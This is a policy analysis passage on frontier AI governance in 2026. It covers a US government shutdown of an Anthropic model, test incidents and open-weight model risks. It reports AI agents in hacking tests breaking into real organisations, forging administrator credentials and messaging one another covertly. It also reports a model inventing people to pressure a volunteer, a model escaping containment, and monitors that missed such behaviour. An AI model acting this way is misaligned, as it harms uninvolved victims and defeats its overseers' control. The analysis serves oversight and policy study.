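Foreign governments worried less about the technical dispute than about their dependence on American decisions. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes the order as the first effective use of a "kill switch" that some Europeans had feared. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, France and the Netherlands made similar points,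 and that some called access to frontier models critical infrastructure. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls the reactions mixed.

The control could defeat its own purpose if foreign customers lose trust in US suppliers. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. In August, five Democratic senators made the same argument about Chinese AI, noting that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order. The rise may have had other causes. An 18-day interruption is probably too short to make many customers switch, but a foreign bank choosing a supplier for the next five years has more reason to worry that the department could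 order another.

### The case for acting within hours

A model that helps people break into computers can do permanent damage in a day, because restoring its filter doesn't recover stolen data. Officials who learn of a bypass on a Friday afternoon may not have time to establish how serious it is. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order on this ground, since it lets the government stop the export first and decide the technical merits later. On this view, a mistaken delay might lead to the loss of a power grid, which is worse than the lost money and inconvenience of a mistaken shutdown.

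Reinsch partly supports this view. He warns against overly strict controls, but he also thinks uncontrolled access to powerful AI is dangerous and doubts that any technical fix is permanent. A government therefore cannot always rely on the developer's next patch. A developer also has a financial reason to believe that a bypass is minor, particularly three days after a launch.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should have such a power. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed that it posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how officials should use the power and what evidence they should need.

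### The case for criteria, reasons and appeal

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could hardly release new models. This follows from the company's statement at launch that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses. A rule needs a way to separate minor bypasses from dangerous ones, and Lutnick's letter did not include one.

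The senators asked for much the same in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but asked it to identify the standards it applies, the officials responsible and the legal authority for each restriction. They also wanted affected companies to receive notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for a decision and a way to appeal. Some Republicans were uneasy too. At the July hearing, Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement.

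Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. This gives developers another reason to follow the process, even though it is voluntary.

Speed and fair procedure conflict less than the two sides suggest. The senators' list includes "standards for emergency action", so they were not asking for a hearing before every shutdown. The EU's emergency power also allows fast action, but the Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken a published law. A similar condition in the United States would have required Lutnick to identify the rule that Anthropic had broken.

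A review soon after the order could have settled much of the rest. The main factual question was whether Fable gave attackers anything that other models on sale did not. Anthropic's engineers were already meeting officials almost daily, and the department had its own testing body. An independent reviewer with access to both sides' results might have answered that question within a few days, while the models stayed off.

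## Models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued about what attackers might do with Claude. A month later, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that models being tested had attacked real organisations that nobody had directed them to target.

The tests measured hacking ability. In a typical test, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Testers switch off some of the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, to see what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

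O'Brien and colleagues had planned mainly for problems with models that customers already used, where a shutdown might cut off a hospital or a power company. A developer can stop a test without disconnecting any customers, so these incidents should have been among the easier ones to contain.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline. In May, the company was training research models it did not intend to release. Agents that should have worked alone began leaving one another messages on an internal software server, and on 26 May one of them used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May.

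On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server by 8 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the messages, and the hacking tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet the same day.

Starting on 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, notified the company, and announced OpenAI's involvement on 21 July.

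The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, and OpenAI made a public statement two days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because engineers had improved the monitoring using what they learned from this incident.

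### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its past tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day they had found three incidents among about 141,000 test runs. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environment. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

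Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most damaging case, Claude extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

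The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude believed that real targets were part of the exercise. In the September assessment, it withdrew part of that explanation, concluding that the models had also dismissed evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed the worst case with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence.

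The change of explanation affects the remedy. Closing an open connection would be enough if the setup alone was at fault, but if the model is also reckless, someone has to monitor it wherever it runs. Monitoring can also fail, since one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on that reasoning, it wrongly classified the targets as simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

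### Three days and one hour at AISI

AISI gave its test models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

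The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes, and within about an hour they had ended every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account on 4 August.

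AISI responded quickly after general network monitoring revealed the problem, but it had no system for watching that test as it ran. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined why the model had behaved this way. In replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so testers can't rely on a clearer prompt alone.

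Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

### A shutdown that did not work

OpenAI has paused its most advanced training twice since July. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

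The company extended its monitoring to every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Under a new rule, the most serious alerts go straight to safety, security and research staff. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

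On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff exceeded their own limit by about two hours.

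OpenAI suspended training, testing and any use of its most capable models with tools. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start training that model again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October.

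| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | What the organisation stopped | Whom it told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internet access from 26 May, break-in from 11 July | OpenAI's security monitoring, 19 July | Active test runs, from 19 July | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic's review, 24 July | All cybersecurity tests, 23 July | Victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
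| Anthropic's fourth | January | Staff collecting records for METR, August | Nothing, as the test had ended months earlier | Victims and the public, by 9 September |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July | All related tests, within about an hour | GitHub first, the public on 4 August |
| OpenAI's training escape | 20 September | Automatic alert, within 15 minutes | The run, after nearly three hours | The public, by 26 September |

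The July and August accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI describe contacting victims but do not mention any report to a regulator. The companies may have filed confidential reports.

### Controls on models before release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company must complete a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the measures, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

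The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic rule gives the order. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the manual stop, so a faster switch would have helped little unless someone had used it sooner. The automatic stop addresses that delay better, but OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in September, so the improvement depends on it working this time.

The reviews control who can use a model as well as what the model can reach. Testing a model before staff use it may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident, says that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI withdrew the model from the few employees who had it, then restored limited access with better monitoring.

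Anthropic made similar changes, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, mostly before the July incidents. After the incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and set conditions for restarting them. Under these conditions, testers should by default run a model with no internet connection and confirm before every test that it has none. They should also closely supervise a test in which they ask the model to try to escape, give the model explicit limits, and have an automatic monitor end any run in which it breaks them.

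These conditions fill a gap in the trusted access schemes from the spring. Vetting outside testers establishes that they are honest and competent, but not that their test environments are isolated. Irregular was presumably honest and competent, yet its test environment had an open connection to the internet.

### Did California's law require a report?

SB 53 had been in force since January, and Pho reported in the summer that it did not cover the OpenAI break-in. The same seems true of most of the incidents. Two of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury, which nobody has reported. A third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised, and the disclosed damage is far below the law's threshold.

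The remaining category, deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials on an internal server, which looks like deception aimed at the company's controls. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this one was designed to measure hacking.

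OpenAI could reply that stealing a practice answer is far less serious than a catastrophe, and that the agents discussed their plans in reasoning the company could read. A court might accept this. The law contains no example of "materially" higher risk, so a developer's lawyers have considerable room to conclude that the developer need not report.

The case for a mandatory report is weaker for Anthropic, because it found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. In AISI's test, the model did deceive a volunteer on a software project, but not its own developer.

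Large developers might have mentioned escapes from test environments in the summaries of internal risks they send to California. But a company that had not thought to monitor its hacking tests would be unlikely to list such escapes.

### What a regulator could have learned from a plan

OpenAI had an incident response plan before the incident. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI publishes the framework to comply with SB 53, and the document also summarises the company's framework under the EU code. It lists ways OpenAI might learn of an incident, such as automated monitoring, employees, customers and the press, and describes in general terms how staff classify an incident, contain it and look for its cause.

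The framework does not specify what would trigger a shutdown, how quickly staff must act, or who can stop a run. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released to customers, and to internal models only "in some cases". An internal research model caused most of the trouble in July. An official who read the framework in June would have known that OpenAI had a response plan, but not whether the company would use it if a research model got onto the internet.

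The full plan would have been more informative. Since July, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. An official who had read the earlier version might have noticed that those rules were vague or missing. However, OpenAI also says it is changing how staff carry out the plan. In May, one team saw the agents' messages, but the people who later needed to know did not hear about them. Reading a plan wouldn't reveal that kind of failure, though an exercise involving both teams might have exposed it.

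A more useful filing would probably have required each developer to list every setting in which a model could run code, whether anyone monitored it in real time, and when staff had last tested the means of stopping the model. OpenAI would have had to record that its reasoning monitors did not cover these hacking tests. Anthropic has said that it monitored some risky tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. An official comparing the two lists could have seen in the spring that both companies were watching some of their riskiest experiments least closely.

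### Failures that a plan would not have prevented

An incident response plan takes effect once somebody notices an incident. Anthropic acted within a day of starting its review, but by then one of the break-ins was six months old. A better plan would have led to an earlier response to that break-in only if it had also required someone to look for incidents.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines had internet access, so both would have written a plan that treated the machines as offline. Checking the connection before each run would have helped more than such a plan. OpenAI staff had tested the closed environment, but agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that served it. No inspector could have warned the company about those flaws, but several layers of protection can make such an escape less likely.

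The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident were among those 198. AISI found that errors in some of its prompts had led agents to think they could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. Models seem more likely to try prohibited means when they can't complete a task by permitted ones. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every problem has a solution.

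A written plan might have done more about the September escape, because staff already knew about the run and had trouble stopping it. The plan could have required whoever acknowledged the alert to check within a few minutes that the automatic shutdown had worked. A rehearsal would have been better still, because it might have revealed the shutdown fault before anyone depended on it.

### Would compulsory reports make companies less candid?

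OpenAI and Anthropic released far more than SB 53 would have required if it had applied. OpenAI published messages in which its agents discussed whether their actions were ethical, and it acknowledged missing early warnings. Anthropic released the full record of its worst incident and corrected its explanation six weeks later. A company's lawyers might remove such admissions if they could lead to a fine.

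Companies might also investigate less. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept collecting records after making a public disclosure. The deadline in SB 53 runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Raising the penalties for incidents that companies find themselves would give them even less reason to look.

A short deadline can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic attributes its overconfident July explanation partly to wanting to disclose quickly. But it could have reported the dates, the victims and the open connection on 30 July without explaining what Claude believed. The EU code already provides for a short first report and a separate, later analysis of causes.

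The argument from candour also assumes that companies will keep volunteering this information, and their record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to search its own records. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, Anthropic's victims might have waited much longer to be told.

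Other incidents became public only when outsiders reported them. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers published evidence on 4 September that agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German website for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Gizmodo asked whether OpenAI had known about the episode before Reuters sought comment, but had not received a reply by the time it published.

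*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further disclosures on 16 September, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. That month, Australian authorities learned that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics site in June. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. The company may have discovered that breach late, in which case a reporting deadline would not have helped much. Outsiders made the German website episode public before OpenAI did.

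Voluntary disclosure also brings scrutiny, which weakens the claim that a mandate is what would make companies disclose less. The Hugging Face incident led to a Senate investigation, and the European Commission demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company watching this might decide to say less next time, and California's law would probably allow that in most of these cases.

Whether a reporting law might make companies less candid depends on what it requires and punishes. The law could require a company to tell victims and one authority the basic facts within a few days, and penalise silence but not the incident itself. Companies would then have little reason to avoid looking for incidents. Officials could keep the reports confidential, as California already does, and companies could still publish longer accounts. The duty would matter most to victims who don't know about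 a break-in, as was the case for the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July.

OpenAI itself has called for some new requirements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the second pause, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face incident in asking governments to make developers, and the companies that host and deploy models, secure the systems they control. OpenAI has already paid for many of these safeguards, so it would gain if its rivals had to do the same. However, its support makes it harder for other large developers to argue that such rules are unworkable.

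## Models whose weights anyone can download

When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, someone could still stop the run by hand because the model was on OpenAI's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses this fallback and its other controls over the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains.

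Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. In a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs of two congressional committees estimated that undoing it in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. Attackers may not need to spend that much. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other open models.

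### What remains of a response plan

In O'Brien and colleagues' first scenario, Company A dealt with dangerous agents by limiting how many prompts customers could send in an hour. If it had published Model A's weights, the limit would have applied only to customers of its own service, and the attackers could have kept running their own copies. Emergency services with copies could also have kept using the model without being on an allowlist.

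| Step in the plan | What the developer can still do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice misuse | Follow the press, police reports and outside research | It has no logs from private copies |
| Block users or cap prompts | Do so on its own service | Private copies keep working |
| Fix a fault or remove an ability | Publish a corrected version | Attackers can keep the old one |
| Shut the model down | Close its own service and ask websites and cloud companies to remove the files | Existing copies remain |
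| Warn authorities, other developers and likely victims | Everything it could do for a closed model | It may not know who is using the model |
| Advise defenders | Publish test results and suggest fixes | Attackers can read public advice too |
| Hold back the next version | Keep the new weights private | Another developer may publish a similar model |

Advice to defenders works only if they have time to follow it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the updates reached users. Telling people to install updates promptly would not protect them during that interval. Security staff may also have more warnings than they can handle. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws in October 2026 that strained emergency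 responders, although closed models can find such flaws too.

Withholding the next version is probably the most powerful measure left, because it at least prevents the developer from making the problem worse. But a company that relies on publishing weights to spread its models would lose much of its reach by keeping the next one private. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could let Moonshot spread the model far beyond its own computers.

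### How far open models are behind

The harm from an open release depends partly on how close the model is to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by taking an open model's score on an index designed to compare models over time and finding when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

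These figures depend on the day they are calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model.

In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months. GLM-5.3, the top open model, scored about as well on an index of cybersecurity skills as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, put the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

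Government testers found that GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, was less far behind closed models in hacking than in overall ability, although the estimates above might suggest the reverse. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a closed model released about four months before it and the overall ability of one released about six months before it. AISI tested the same model on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks, and estimated a gap of four to seven months. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

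The estimated gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the shorter estimates may somewhat understate the gap. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which none of these comparisons can count.

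### What the gap means for restricted releases

A restricted release gives defenders time only until a similar open model appears. Fasano and colleagues say that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published one about three months later.

Some observers concluded even before then that restrictions had lost their purpose. Uren (2026) argued this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, the month to which AISI dates GLM-5.2. That conclusion seems too strong, because Glasswing's partners had already used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws. But a head start of about five months helps a browser maker that updates its product every few weeks much more than it helps a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

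Once anyone can download an equally capable model, vetting customers for the older closed one mainly inconveniences honest users, so a restriction on a particular model needs a review date. The developer may still have good reason to restrict its newest model, which has no open equivalent yet.

Vetting might also lengthen the gap. The House chairs report that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, better identity checks on closed models could slow the progress of open ones. However, the grey market in Claude accounts suggests such checks are hard to enforce.

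### How existing rules treat open models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models with free and open-source licences from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and certain information about the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The developer of a leading open model must therefore assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model must.

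The duties are harder to carry out once the weights are public. The EU code may require a signatory to recall a model, but neither the company nor the European Commission can recall copies on other people's machines. So the company's assessment before publication matters more than anything it can do afterward.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so its transparency and framework duties apply to open releases too. But the framework's security section has to cover only unreleased weights. Unauthorised access to weights, one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, hardly makes sense for files that anyone may download. The developer must still report a catastrophe involving the model, but it cannot see how private copies are used, so it might learn of the model's role only from the police.

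A foreign developer with revenue below SB 53's threshold is exempt from both the framework requirement and the fines. Its revenue does not determine how dangerous its model is, especially when it gives the weights away.

The White House testing framework of August 2026 reportedly excludes open-weight models. The Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) calls this a strange place to draw the line. American companies can volunteer closed models for government tests, although they could withdraw those models later and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington considered banning open models that summer and decided against it.

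### Competition, research and defence

Users of an open model don't depend on its developer, which makes a recall impossible but is also what supporters value. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change or discontinue it. A Canadian company using an open model in June 2026 would have kept it when the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. A bank could use an open model to search its payment system for weaknesses without leaving a record of them on Anthropic's computers. Some safety research also requires access to weights.

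According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made a related argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, which had admitted only about 200 organisations by June. But attackers get an open model at the same time as those small teams and need to find only one unfixed flaw.

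Other benefits do not depend on publishing the most capable models. Mozilla, which supports open AI, cites speech models for te reo Māori and a phone app that diagnoses disease in cassava plants offline. A law limited to frontier models would not affect projects like these.

Critics emphasise that a developer cannot undo a mistake once people have downloaded the model. After the Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could train a new filter and apply it to every customer. Z.ai could publish a better-protected GLM-5.3, but people could keep using the version they already had. The House chairs also cite reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a private copy, DeepSeek could not have stopped the attacker by blocking an account.

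Companies that sell closed models benefit if governments accept this argument. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who now works at OpenAI, calling a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape".

### Would domestic rules push users to Chinese models?

If American rules delay American open models or make them more expensive, users may download Chinese models instead. The public would then face similar risks from models whose developers American officials can't inspect or fine.

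The House chairs' report gives some support to this displacement argument. It examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) used Chinese models. American companies choose these models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and the chairs found no competitive American open model at a similar price. The savings can be large. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

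The report shows that companies will readily use a foreign model when it saves money, but it attributes their choices to price and performance, not to safety law. Amazon also released Ergo in December 2026, eleven months after California's SB 53 took effect, so the law did not prevent a large company from publishing weights. Writing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model.

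By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is already about three months behind the best Chinese one. A compulsory three-month wait for American developers alone could roughly double that gap, while a two-week wait would make much less difference.

The chairs want to restrict the use of Chinese models and help American developers compete. Their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a "bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures could reduce American companies'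 dependence on Chinese suppliers, but would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

### What a law could require before release

Developers of open models often sell access through an API before publishing the weights, so they already have time to act on new evidence. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, delaying the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards and giving selected security partners access in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

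A law could make such a period compulsory for frontier models. Government testers can work quickly when they have access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. A fuller assessment would take longer. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Developers would also have to protect the weights during this period, because a theft would end it early.

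Tests before release would need to reflect what users can do with downloaded weights. The developer of a closed model can reasonably count its filters and account bans as safeguards, but a developer about to publish weights should test the model after trying to remove its refusals and train it further for dangerous tasks. The law would also have to require the developer to cancel or postpone the release if the results crossed a threshold set in advance.

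The response plan would focus on steps that still work after release. It could name the agencies and software maintainers to warn, who would get test results and access to the model before the weights become public. It could also specify what later evidence would lead the company to withhold its next model, and who would decide.

A government could require developers to get approval before publishing the most dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, and the case for licensing is stronger when a regulator cannot correct a mistake afterwards. The regulator would have to consider what attackers can already download. Blocking Ergo would have achieved little if Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had already been available for four weeks, was at least as capable in every dangerous area. An approval rule would matter most for the developer of the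 most capable open model, and in December 2026 that developer was Chinese. American or European officials could stop domestic companies from hosting an unapproved Chinese model, but they would need China's cooperation to stop its publication.

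## Proposals for stronger duties in Washington and London

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law requiring frontier developers to control access to their models or prepare for incidents. Members of both legislatures tried to change that in 2026. Members of Congress introduced complete bills, whose text shows what each would have required in the June dispute over Claude and in the summer's test break-ins. The main British proposal is a report with no legal force, in which a parliamentary committee asks the government to take new powers.

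### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a separate bill on frontier models, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees that day and lists no later step.

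As in California, the bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company that spent $5 billion on research and sold almost nothing would not face the heavier duties, however capable its models were.

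The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. These duties resemble those in California's SB 53, but the bill adds two provisions that SB 53 lacks. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and companies would have to send that official an unredacted copy of anything they published with redactions. The Under Secretary could therefore read the incident section in full before an emergency and, if the minimum requirements were detailed enough, reject a single vague paragraph.

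The bill would not require developers to vet their customers. Developers would publish a transparency report for each new model, listing restrictions on its use, "if any". A company that released a model confidentially for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, could delay publishing the report if it sent the Under Secretary a copy by the day of the release.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would "loss of control", which the bill does not define. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in on that ground. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, but the government could still act only on very large dangers.

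### An emergency stop with a timetable

The bill's section on emergency orders would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (as in SB 53, a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property). An order could apply to everyone, to certain categories of people, or to certain channels of access, so the Secretary could impose an allowlist or a ban on foreign users in an emergency. The bill contains no standing requirement for either.

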